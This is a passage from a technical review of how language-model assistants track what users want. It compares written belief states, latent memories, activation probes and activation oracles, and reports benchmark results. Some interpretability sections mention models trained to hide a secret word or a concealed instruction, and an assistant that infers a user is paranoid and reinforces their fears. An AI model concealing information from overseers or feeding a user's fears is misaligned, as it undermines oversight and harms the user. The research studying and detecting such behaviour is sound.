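
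Suppose Italian has probability 0.6 and Indian 0.4, and there is a 10% chance that the user switches from one to the other. The first step gives Italian $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$ and Indian 0.42. The system asks "Italian?" and hears "no". Suppose it hears "no" from 20% of users who want Italian, because of noise on the line, and from 90% of those who want Indian. Then

$$b_{\text{new}}(\text{Italian}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.58}{0.2 \times 0.58 + 0.9 \times 0.42} = \frac{0.116}{0.494} \approx 0.23$$

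and Indian rises to about 0.77. The system now has a good second guess, and it also knows that it should probably confirm it.

The number of possible states is the main obstacle. Thirty slots with ten values each, plus "none", give $11^{30}$ combinations, or more than $10^{31}$. The Cambridge restaurant system avoids tracking every combination by keeping separate probabilities for each slot, but this loses the connections between slots. If a user is equally likely to want a cheap Italian restaurant or an expensive French one, Italian and expensive each have probability 0.5. Multiplying them gives an expensive Italian restaurant a probability of 0.25, when it should be zero.

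Chattopadhayay and Halder run the update in a separate program and show the language model only the resulting probabilities. On a standard decision puzzle and a simulated network attack, they report better outcomes and better-calibrated beliefs than with a language model that describes its uncertainty in prose. The probabilities represent doubt in a form anyone can read, so a system doesn't need a latent state to represent it. But someone has to list the possible states and supply $T$ and $Z$, which is difficult if users can ask for anything.

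### Agent-BRACE writes its doubts down

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses words instead of numbers. One language model writes a list of claims and gives each one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "possible" to "unknown". A second model chooses the next action from the goal, these claims and the latest observation, without seeing the earlier history. For the voice assistant, the first model might label "The user wants Italian food" as "probable" and "The user wants Indian food" as "possible".

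Singh and colleagues trained both models together on a text adventure game, and tested them on that game and two others. The table gives the average share of tasks completed:

| Version | Model with 3 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to act on the full history | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only "confirmed" and "unknown" as labels | 68.3% | 65.3% |
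| Claims from a model without joint training | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary from a model without joint training | 39.4% | 45.3% |

Finer labels helped both models. Based on the two bottom rows, labelled claims seem to improve results by 11 or 12 points over a plain summary. On the cooking tasks, however, the larger model did better with the full history, completing 75.5% of them compared with 69.0% with Agent-BRACE.

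The labels are less reliable as probabilities. Singh and colleagues converted them to numbers and calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. The score fell from 0.40 to 0.28 as the game went on. Singh and colleagues call this better than chance, but a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. The conversion may partly explain the poor score, because it gives "unknown" a probability of 0. A model therefore gets the same penalty for labelling a true statement "unknown" as for labelling it false.

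### LAMB keeps its hypotheses in vectors

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, argue that text is a poor container for several hypotheses. Each hypothesis has to repeat the evidence it shares with the others, and every rewrite may drop a finding or an alternative too early. LAMB has one common vector for the shared evidence and eight others for the competing hypotheses, each with a weight $w_i$. During training, it learns to predict facts $y_1, \dots, y_Q$ about its surroundings like this:

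$$p(y_1, \dots, y_Q) = \sum_i w_i \prod_q p_i(y_q)$$

If two equally likely hypotheses are a cheap Italian restaurant and an expensive French one, an expensive Italian restaurant has probability $0.5 \times (1 \times 0) + 0.5 \times (0 \times 1) = 0$. The formula preserves the connection between cuisine and price, which separate slot probabilities lose.

After each action, LAMB compares how well the hypotheses predicted the outcome:

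$$\epsilon_i = \ell_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \ell_j, \qquad \ell_i = \log p_i(\text{outcome})$$

where $K$ is the number of hypotheses. With two hypotheses that gave the outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the scores are +0.69 and −0.69. A learned network uses these scores to update the vectors, and another then computes new weights. Unlike the POMDP update, this doesn't guarantee that the weights are correct probabilities, even if the predictions are.

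Ding and colleagues tested LAMB on household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), instructions in a grid world (BabyAI) and a survival game (Crafter). The scores are the percentage of tasks completed for the first two and average progress for the others:

| System | Memory | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | vectors | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
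| PABU | text summary | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| Agent-BRACE | labelled claims | 30.5 | 28.0 | 71.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the tasks | full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without such training | full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

LAMB's results are strong evidence that a latent state can work well. LAMB is built on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, yet it beats Gemini 3 Flash on three of the four tests. Its lead over Agent-BRACE is harder to interpret because LAMB learns by imitating expert actions, while the acting model in Agent-BRACE learns only from whether it succeeds.

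The use of vectors alone doesn't explain the result either, because the system depends on what its memory contains. When Ding and colleagues replaced LAMB's memory with the same number of unstructured vectors, its ALFWorld score fell to 46.5%, well below the 80.0% it scored with no memory passed to the part that chooses actions.

### Labelling and new domains

Richer written states take more work to label. For the dataflow system, annotators wrote programs for the user's turns in 41,517 dialogues. *Simplifying Dataflow Dialogue Design* (2022) presumes this took thousands of hours. Two more annotators reviewed each test dialogue, and they left only 75% of the turns unchanged. Programs are also harder to predict than slots, and Andreas and colleagues' model predicted the whole program correctly for 66.5% of test turns. They describe slot-based states as "easy to train but hard to extend", and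 latent ones as so unconstrained that end-to-end training fails to learn suitable states.

Later systems need far fewer labels. Lam and colleagues generate most of their training dialogues with a simulator and about 900 sentence templates that work in any domain. With 2% of the usual amount of hand-labelled data, their model got 79% of turns exactly right on MultiWOZ, though on a test set with new, cleaner labels. To add a domain, a developer declares its queries, actions and data types. In low-data tests, Q-TOD matched the earlier best system with only 5% of the training data, partly because a query in words doesn't depend on the slots of a particular database.

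Prompting reduces the work further. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the database's schema and fewer than ten examples for a test on tables with linked passages. Its exact-match score came within 8.9 percentage points of that of the best system, which had learned from 62,000 examples. Trackers that read slot descriptions can likewise handle unfamiliar services, but prompted trackers still do much worse than trained ones on MultiWOZ.

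Latent systems avoid state labels, but their training data can be inconsistent or incomplete. Saley, Das and colleagues (2023) point out in *DKAF* that a company often has only the latest copy of its database. Suppose an agent told a customer last month that no Italian restaurant was available, and the current database lists one. The reply contradicts the database, which misleads a system that learns from both, whereas the state label "Italian" would still be right. They also note that human agents often look things up in a separate application, so the chat logs contain no queries. Methods that depend on logged queries, such as Hudeček and Dušek's, can't use those logs.

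### Errors, forgetting and delay

When the reply depends on a written state, mistakes in the state affect the reply. On MultiWOZ, the dataflow tracker averaged 3.07 turns before its first wrong state, and TRADE averaged 2.73, in conversations of about seven turns. The effects could be worse in live use, because recorded conversations continue as if the system had replied correctly, so a tracker can pick up a missed value from the clerk's next message. Both trackers date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones make fewer mistakes.

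The damage also depends on what other information the system receives. When Tian and colleagues gave Q-TOD the correct database entries instead of the ones its query retrieved, entity F1 on KVRET rose from 71.1 to 72.0, and from 73.4 to 76.2 with a larger model. Faulty queries and searches therefore account for little of Q-TOD's error on KVRET, perhaps because the conversations are short and the reply generator receives them in full.

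The strongest argument for latent states comes from long tasks. In one test, Ding and colleagues had an agent inspect a place and then take eight unrelated actions. They then checked whether a reader could use the agent's memory to pick out what it had seen from four options. The reader chose correctly 33% of the time with PABU's summary, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 100% of the time with LAMB's vectors. The full written history also scored 100%, so the loss came from summarizing, not from using words. But a full history keeps growing, while LAMB's memory stays the same size.

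Forgetting also affected what the agents did. On the household tasks, 20% of PABU's actions repeated a failed attempt without fixing the cause, and none of LAMB's did. According to Ding and colleagues, text summaries tend to record that the agent tried something but not whether it failed or why.

Writing the summary also takes time. PABU took 42.0 seconds and generated 499 tokens per household task, while LAMB took 18.5 seconds and generated 211 tokens for about the same number of actions. But explicit text isn't always slower. AgentEvol, which reads the full history without rewriting it, took 12.3 seconds, despite reading almost five times as much text as LAMB.

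It is unclear how far these advantages would carry over to dialogue. LAMB's training uses true facts from the simulator, such as where a mug is, and without them its ALFWorld score falls from 92.5% to 86.5%. But no simulator can provide the true goals of a real user. To train LAMB the same way on real conversations, people would have to label the dialogue states, work that latent systems were supposed to avoid.

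## Can a language model's hidden dialogue state be read from its activations?

Assistants built on language models usually don't write out a dialogue state unless asked. They read the conversation and then search, book or reply. If such a model keeps track of what the user wants, it does so in its activations, the vectors it computes for every word at every layer. Probes can read part of this information, and researchers have recently trained language models to describe another model's activations in sentences.

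### Training and controlling a probe

To build a probe for the food slot, researchers run a finished model on labelled conversations and leave its weights alone. From each conversation they save the vector $h$ that the model computed at one chosen layer and word. They then fit a small classifier that predicts the label $v$ from $h$:

$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_v^\top h + b_v)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(w_{v'}^\top h + b_{v'})}$$

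This training changes only the probe's weights, $w_v$ and $b_v$, and the test uses conversations left out of training. In the altered two-number network, for example, the probe would learn to use the sign of the second number.

A probe can score highly for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. It can recover the word "French" from the vector at that word, whatever the model does with it. A network with random weights still passes on some of its input, so a probe can do quite well on a model that has learned nothing. A flexible probe with enough examples may also learn to derive the answer from the raw words. Researchers therefore train the same probe on an untrained network, on plain word embeddings or on shuffled labels. Only the margin over these controls is evidence of what the model has learned.

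Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the two-number state had a third number that is 1 if the user has asked for a phone number, and the next layer multiplied that number by zero. A probe could read it perfectly, but changing it would never affect the scores for Italian and French. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the vectors and watch what the model does, as in an edit test on a written state. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be at another word or in a form the probe can't pick up.

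### Probes on dialogue systems in 2020 and 2021

The first probes on neural dialogue systems gave discouraging results. Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, trained small recurrent networks and transformers on everyday English conversations, then probed them for eight skills. One task was to identify the kind of action a MultiWOZ user was performing, such as making a request. The probe got 69.7% right from a recurrent network's encoder state but 88.1% from a plain average of the same network's word embeddings, so the encoder had made the information harder to find. Larger networks with pre-training nearly closed this gap, except for the transformer.

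Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), in *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*, probed systems trained on MultiWOZ itself, including a version of HRED, one of the latent systems that Jin and colleagues criticized. The table gives the probes' F1 scores, in percent:

| Encoder | All slots so far, untrained | All slots so far, trained | All values so far, untrained | All values so far, trained |
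|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention | 30.2 | 52.0 | 12.6 | 18.7 |
| HRED | 19.8 | 30.3 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Transformer | 62.9 | 22.8 | 39.6 | 5.6 |

Training helped the recurrent networks somewhat, but a probe recovered very few of the values from HRED's vectors. The transformer's replies most resembled the human ones, yet its probe scores fell sharply during training. It may still have kept track of the user, because the probe received an average over all the words, and a transformer can store a detail at one word and retrieve it from there. The later experiments suggest that language models do something like this.

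### Slots at the point of action, values where the user gave them

Dokme and Heck probed eight language models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. The models have 7 to 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 or early 2025. Each model read a conversation and wrote a database query without writing a state first. The researchers trained the main probes on 56,728 user turns from MultiWOZ and tested them on 999 other conversations. They chose which layer to probe in each model in advance, roughly 70% of the way through the network, so they could not pick whichever layer gave the best result.

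The ranges cover the eight models. "Before acting" means the last position before the model starts to write its query.

| What the probe looks for | Where it looks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Active domain, such as restaurants | before acting | F1 0.926–0.976 |
| Slots that the user has constrained | before acting | F1 0.752–0.808 |
| Details that the user has requested | before acting | F1 0.662–0.802 |
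| Exact value of a slot | at the words where the user gave it | 96.1–99.3% correct |
| Exact value of a slot | before acting, three turns later | 18.2–31.3% correct |
| Exact value of a slot | after the researchers supply the slot's name | 61.8–94.2% correct |

Just before a model acts, its vector therefore shows fairly well that the user cares about food and price range, but seldom that they want cheap French food.

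The scores for values at their first mention are less impressive than they look. These models read from left to right, so the vector at "French" depends only on that word and the ones before it, and can't reflect anything said later. The transcript already shows that the user once said "French". The low scores before the model acts are more informative, because a transformer's design allows it to gather all the current values there.

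The last row suggests that the models look up a value when they are about to write it. Dokme and Heck added the start of a query, up to the name of the slot, and trained the same type of probe at that point. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 94.2% for Llama-70B and from 18.2% to 61.8% for Qwen-7B. Qwen-7B's accuracy reached 82% to 98% for slots with a short list of values, such as price range, but stayed between 3% and 36% for names, times and booking numbers. The model presumably copies a name from the conversation word by word, without first forming a vector that identifies the whole name.

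The researchers also used shuffled labels as a control for the slot result. When they compressed each vector to 32 numbers, the slot probe for Qwen-7B had an F1 of 0.425, against 0.265 with shuffled labels. With the full vector, it had an F1 of 0.794. The vector does contain information about slots, but that information is spread across it rather than held in a small part that someone could read directly.

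*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. Models read a description of seven boxes and a series of changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1", and then had to complete a statement of what one box contained. At the last word before the answer, probes on CodeLlama-13B predicted with almost 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned earlier was in that box. Probes that predicted which box each such object was in stayed below 30%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant details once it is clear which box matters, rather than keeping track of all the boxes as they read.

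If dialogue works the same way, there may be no complete latent state to read. A tracker that writes "French; cheap" determines both values before the system uses them. A model that retrieves each value only as it writes the query might never hold both in one vector. If so, we couldn't check whether its complete dialogue state is correct, because it wouldn't have one.

### The value that the user has replaced

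In the restaurant example, the user replaces "Italian" from turn 1 with "French" at turn 4, but both words remain in the conversation. Dokme and Heck studied 304 such replacements in the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD). A probe that had to choose between the two values, each at its own mention, correctly identified the old one in 87% to 90% of cases and the new one in 89% to 94%. Guessing would give 50%.

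It is harder to read which value currently applies. The researchers wrote pairs of conversations that contain the same two values and differ only in a final cue that determines which one applies. A probe of the activations at the point of action identified the current value only 51% to 59% of the time. More flexible probes, tried on four of the models, did no better.

The models themselves often chose the right value. Llama-70B chose correctly in both conversations of a pair 72.1% of the time, although Qwen-7B did so for only 2.7% of pairs. On the items that the probe got wrong, the two largest models and Mistral-24B still chose the right value in 76% to 82% of cases. So the probe's failure reflects the limits of the probe. The information might be spread over several positions, or the models might work out the answer only while writing it.

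### Hiding and replacing what the user said

Dokme and Heck next tested whether the models use these earlier words. In one experiment, they blocked all later positions from attending to the words in which the user had given a value at least three turns before. The share of cases in which the models chose the right value fell from 47–61% to 20–24%. Hiding an equally long stretch of other words changed this share by less than one percentage point. The slot probes' results hardly changed, so the models still represented that the user had a requirement about food, for example, but could no longer retrieve what it was.

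A second experiment changed the value. The researchers took the vectors at the user's original words and replaced them with vectors from a twin conversation in which the user had asked for something else. They measured

$$m = \log P(v_b) - \log P(v_a)$$

where $v_a$ is the value in the conversation and $v_b$ the substitute. For Llama-8B, the average of $m$ went from −4.91 to +3.80. Odds of about 136 to 1 in favour of the original value became odds of about 45 to 1 in favour of the substitute. Across the eight models, the share of queries that contained the substitute rose from around 10% to between 58% and 67%. Random vectors, vectors for an unrelated value, and the right vectors in the wrong place all failed to reverse the preference.

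The models passed this edit test, which seems to be missing for written states such as Sequicity's. But editing a latent state is less precise than editing a written one, where changing "French" to "Chinese" leaves "cheap" as it was. After the latent edits, the values the model would have written for other slots matched the original ones in only 91% to 94% of cases.

Dokme and Heck used the same method to test what happens to a value that no longer applies. In 214 pairs of conversations, the user gives the same value at the same place, but in one conversation of each pair a closing remark replaces it. Hiding the original mention reduced the log-odds for the value by an average of 14.66 when it still applied and 6.31 when the user had replaced it. Some reduction is expected in either case, because the value occurs nowhere else. The difference is evidence that the models take the replacement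 into account, but they don't disregard the old value altogether, since hiding it still lowered its log-odds.

On the turn when the user changes a value, all eight models depend more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of the models show no clear difference, and the other four depend more on the old mention. Those four may still be using the new value, because the experiment hides only the first mention of each value, and the user or the system may have repeated the new one in the meantime.

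### Three ways to leave out a requirement

With a latent state, critics say, nobody can tell whether a wrong reply comes from the state or from a later step. Dokme and Heck tried to tell, for queries that left out something a simulated user had asked for. They combined the slot probe with a second measurement, in which they supplied the name of the missing slot and compared the model's probabilities for the right value and its strongest rival. This sorts most omissions into three groups:

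- In a structure failure, the probe finds no sign that the slot is active.
- In a binding failure, the slot is active but the model prefers a wrong value.
- In a deployment failure, the slot is active and the model doesn't prefer a wrong value, but the query omits the requirement anyway.

A case counts as ambiguous if either measurement is unclear. The researchers then let the model write its query again up to the same point, added only the name of the missing slot, and checked whether the model filled in the right value.

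| Type of omission | Qwen-7B, cases | Qwen-7B, repaired | Llama-8B, cases | Llama-8B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
| Ambiguous | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

Suppose a user asks for cheap French food and the model searches only for French restaurants. If this is a deployment failure in Qwen-7B, adding the words "price range" nearly always makes the model write "cheap", so it could have used the information but didn't. In all six models given this test, the reminder repaired more deployment failures than structure failures.

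The sorting is useful but rough. Part of the difference in repair rates follows from the definition of a deployment failure, which is a case in which the model doesn't prefer a wrong value once it is given the slot's name. Nearly half of Qwen-7B's structure failures also disappeared when the model was given the name, so an inactive slot in the probe's output doesn't necessarily mean that the requirement is lost. The mix also varies a lot between models, with deployment failures making up 11% of omissions for Mistral-7B and 55% for OLMo-7B.

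A different error is to search for a value the user has given up. This was fairly rare in a larger set of simulated conversations, where Qwen-7B did it in 29 of 753 opportunities and Llama-8B in 121 of 884. Hiding the outdated mention corrected 17 of the 29 errors and 47 of the 121, while hiding other words corrected about a tenth or fewer. In conversations that the models had handled correctly, hiding the outdated mention did almost no harm, but hiding the current one broke 90% of Qwen-7B's queries and 84% of Llama-8B's. So outdated words directly cause some of these errors. However, hiding the outdated mention requires knowing which one it is, and this experiment used labels to identify it.

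### An agent that knows where the wall is

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same separation between information and action outside dialogue. Their agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, moves through a small grid drawn in text, where it has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step, probes estimate where the agent is and whether it has the key, and a second model infers from the agent's past moves how much it values each position. The gap between belief and action is then

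$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

where $a$ is the action taken, $T(s,a)$ the position it leads to from $s$, and $g$ the inferred value of that position. The averages are over the positions that the probe considers possible. Suppose the probe gives 80% to a cell from which going left is worth 1 and going up is worth 0, and 20% to a cell where these values are reversed. Going left is then worth 0.8 on average and going up 0.2. An agent that goes up has a gap of 0.6.

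Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The probes became less accurate after reasoning, which suggests that reasoning didn't help by giving the model a clearer idea of where it was. On positions they hadn't seen in training, they located the agent to within one cell 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% after it. The size of the gap should be treated with some caution, because the inferred values predicted the agent's move only 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after it, with four moves to choose from. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases that don't depend on inferred values. When asked directly, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way, but it walked into the wall anyway.

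They then compared edits to the reasoning text with edits to the activations. When they gave the model reasoning from a different situation, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that went with that reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to its original action. Adding one sentence in favour of the runner-up action changed the model's choice every time when the model was less than 70% sure, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95% sure.

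A probe could predict quite well how settled the model's decision was from its activations at the last 12 words of reasoning, but editing those activations mostly failed to produce the intended action. Pushing them towards a particular action worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the activations at all 12 words with those from another decision worked in 20.8%.

These failures don't contradict the successful substitutions in Dokme and Heck's study, which replaced the vectors at the words from which the model later retrieved the value. Okcu and colleagues edited a place where a probe could measure how firm the model's decision was, which may not be where the choice of action comes from. An engineer therefore can't tell from a good probe score where to intervene. Text was much easier to change to good effect, which matters for the comparison with written states.

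### Showing users the model's picture of them

Probes can also show users what a model has inferred about them. TalkTuner, a prototype dashboard from 2024, uses linear probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, and displays the estimates. The user can correct them, which changes the model's internal representation of the user as well as the display.

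A dashboard for slots could work in a similar way. It could show that the model encodes a requirement about food and one about price, and the user would notice if the area was missing. The user could then correct the latent state, which is one of the main advantages of a written one. But the evidence from MultiWOZ suggests that such a dashboard would have trouble showing the values. It could list the slots from a probe and take the values from the transcript, but then it would show what the user said rather than how the model interpreted it.

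Each probe measures one thing that its designers chose in advance. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, trained decoders that extract an assistant's beliefs about its user from the activations. Their example is an assistant that infers its user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. The decoders were more accurate than asking the assistant directly, and they predicted how the assistant would behave after targeted changes to the assistant's internal workings. The second result matters more for checking, because it ties the decoders' output to the assistant's behavior.

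### Asking one model about another's activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extend an approach called LatentQA, in which a language model takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation, followed by a question, such as whether a film review is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own vector $h_i$, after scaling it to the same length:

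$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\| \frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations.

The researchers tested whether the oracle could reveal information that wasn't in the text. In one task, they had trained models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the oracle identified a concealed instruction that a model was following 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These are real gains, but the oracle still failed to name the secret word about four times out of five, so an assistant's developer could hardly rely on it.

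An oracle could in principle answer the question "What food does the user want?" from the activations alone. But it might answer "Italian" because that is a common preference, or because it received the activations at the word "Italian" and recognized the word. In either case, the answer would not show which cuisine the model was about to search for.

Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short English text $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a vector. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the quantity that the pair learns to minimize as

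$$\mathbb{E}_h\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[1 - \cos(\mathrm{AR}(z), h)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed vector and the cosine measures how closely its direction matches that of $h$. If the text leaves out something that shapes the activation, the reconstruction should get worse.

The descriptions can contain information that the model doesn't give when asked about the text itself. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages. It asks Qwen3-8B to name attributes such as the writer's native language, with the question worded in 32 ways. For almost every wording, the model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. An assistant's activations may therefore contain information about its users that it wouldn't report and that no slot was designed to hold.

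### Checking the description itself

Describing an activation adds another step that can go wrong. "The user wants French food" might misstate what the vector encodes, or it might accurately describe a vector that encodes the wrong request. Even if the description and the vector are both correct, the model might not use that vector to produce its reply.

A description can be false even if the activations can be reconstructed well from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that the autoencoders for three Claude models recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but that this figure measures how well the vectors match, not whether the description's claims are true. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a private code in which "Italian" stands for French, as could SEDST's two decoders. According to *Train the Model, Not the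 Reader* (2026), the method's designers warn that the training objective doesn't force the text to be faithful.

That paper also corrects the reconstruction score for chance:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstructed vector, and the floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and the wrong activations. If the cosine is 0.85 and the floor is 0.60, the corrected score is 0.625. The paper judges faithfulness one claim at a time, which makes sense for a dialogue state because a description could be right about the cuisine and wrong about the price.

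A more direct check is to swap the activation given to the reader. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this while keeping the list of candidate answers fixed, and tests whether their ranking changes. If a reader still answered "Italian" after receiving activations from a conversation about Chinese food, its answer would not be based on those activations. A reader that passes this check responds to the activation, though its answer may still be wrong.

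*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the reading of an activation into two stages. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate model answers questions using only the reconstruction. This improved the recovery of details by up to 9.3 percentage points over the strongest earlier method. If an answer is wrong, people can check whether the reconstruction was already wrong. But a faithful reconstruction repeats what the user said, which is already in the transcript.

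If an activation oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles with such blind spots. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check, and reports that an oracle's stated confidence can be almost useless for judging whether it is right. A partial remedy is to ask several times and keep only the answers on which most samples agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) explores this technique as a measure of uncertainty. It filters out random inventions, but an oracle that has learned to associate restaurants with Italian food could give the same wrong answer every time.

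Labelled conversations remain the most dependable way to check a dialogue state. Researchers could ask an oracle for the value of every slot and score its answers against the labels, as they would a tracker's. They could then replace the relevant activations and see whether the model's query changes as expected from those answers. Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on secrets and hidden training objectives, so their results don't show how an oracle would score on slots.

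### What is left of the argument

Developers can compare a trained network's latent state with labels by using a probe, which predicts the labels from the network's vectors. The substitution experiments show that some of those vectors control what the model writes. The comparison requires labelled conversations, and developers have to fit new probes whenever the model's weights change.

Developers can also locate faults, at least for groups of errors. They can learn that a model often registers a requirement but leaves it out of the query, which calls for a different remedy than failing to register it at all. The diagnosis is less reliable for a single conversation because a quarter to a half of omissions are ambiguous, depending on the model.

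Probes almost always identify a value at the point where the user names it, so there is little support there for the worry that vectors confuse similar products. When the model acts, names are among the hardest values to read, which makes them hard to check. This isn't evidence that the model confuses them, because it can still copy a name from the conversation.

Nobody can yet read a complete and current state from a language model's activations as it acts. Suppose a probe finds each active slot 80% of the time and its misses are independent. It would find all four of a user's requirements in only 41% of cases ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$), and it would still have to determine their values and which of those the user had since replaced. A probe also detects only what its designers trained it to detect. If they didn't include noise, it would miss a wish for somewhere quiet, as would a written state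 with no slot for noise. Someone could ask an oracle about noise, but would then have to check its answer. A person can read all the values recorded in a written state at once and compare them with the conversation, though testing whether the model acts on them requires the same kind of experiment as for a hidden state.

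## Do language-model assistants work better when they write the state down?

Most assistants built on language models now choose actions directly from the conversation, so their tool calls are the only explicit record of how they interpreted the user's goal.

Suppose the user in the restaurant example switches to French food and the assistant calls `find_restaurant(food="French")`. A developer who reads the log can see that "cheap" is missing, but only after the search has run. If the assistant had to write a full state first, a person or a program could check it before the search. Developers will be more willing to add this step if it also makes the assistant work better.

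### Lower success in longer conversations

Dokme and Heck cite work by Laban and colleagues and by Tack and colleagues showing that language models lose track of the user's intent over many turns. In *No Action Without a NOD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents on τ²-Bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or flight bookings under a company's rules. They sorted the tasks by conversation length. Agents that worked from the conversation alone completed 50.5% of retail tasks in the shortest third and 29.0% in the longest. For airline tasks, the figures were 45.0% and 17.6%.

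This needn't mean the agents forgot what the customer wanted. Harder tasks take longer, and a conversation may run long because the agent has already made a mistake. A better test is to compare how the same model does with and without a written state.

### Writing the whole state before each search

Dokme and Heck ran such a test on MultiWOZ with five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each system talked to a simulated user with one of 1,000 goals about a hotel, a restaurant or an attraction. The system's queries determined what happened next, unlike in a recorded conversation, so a wrong query could disrupt the rest of the dialogue.

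In the basic version, the model read the conversation and wrote a database query. In the prompted version, the same model also wrote the user's complete state, and ordinary code turned that state into the query. Some of these prompts included five or ten examples from MultiWOZ. Another version took the state from a small T5 tracker that the researchers had trained on 22,083 labelled turns. A fourth version used a controller that edited the model's query using a probe. For reference, the researchers also built queries from the true state.

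The table gives averages over the five models. A draft is the query the model wrote on the same turn from the conversation alone.

| Version | Tasks completed | Queries exactly right | Right drafts left right | Wrong drafts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No written state | 27.2% | 31.8% | – | – |
| Prompted state, no examples | 32.8% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| Prompted state, 5 examples | 34.8% | 38.4% | 52.2% | 23.8% |
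| Prompted state, 10 examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Trained T5 tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
| Query from the true state | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | – |

Every version with a written state completed more tasks on average than the basic one. But when the draft query was already right, the prompted state replaced it with a wrong one about half the time, and the T5 tracker about a third of the time.

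The assistant could still complete more tasks because many wrong queries are harmless. If all the French restaurants in the centre are cheap, a query that leaves out "cheap" returns the same restaurants. The share of queries that returned the right set of places rose from 37.9% to between 44.5% and 50.4% with a prompted state. For Qwen-7B, ten examples lowered the share of exactly right queries from 48.7% to 37.9%, yet the share of completed tasks rose from 41.5% to 45.4%.

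The gain also varied widely between models. Without examples, the prompted state raised OLMo-7B's task success from 13.0% to 29.2% but lowered that of OLMo-32B, the largest model in the comparison, from 57.7% to 56.3%. Excluding OLMo-7B reduces the average gain from 5.6 points to about 3. OLMo-7B had the most room to improve, since only 6.8% of its own queries were right.

Part of the benefit may have come from the prompt. The prompt for the state listed only the current domain's slots, while the prompt for the basic query listed the slots of all three domains. When Dokme and Heck used a program to delete invalid slots and values from the drafts, the share of exactly right queries rose from 31.8% to 44.5%, more than any of the prompted states achieved. They calculated this from logged queries without rerunning the conversations, so we don't know how many more tasks the assistants would have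 completed.

Even when given the true state, the systems completed 42.3% of the tasks. Dokme and Heck don't treat that figure as a strict ceiling, but it suggests that most failures in this test had little to do with tracking what the user wanted. The models also had to write the replies, which could be wrong even when the query was right.

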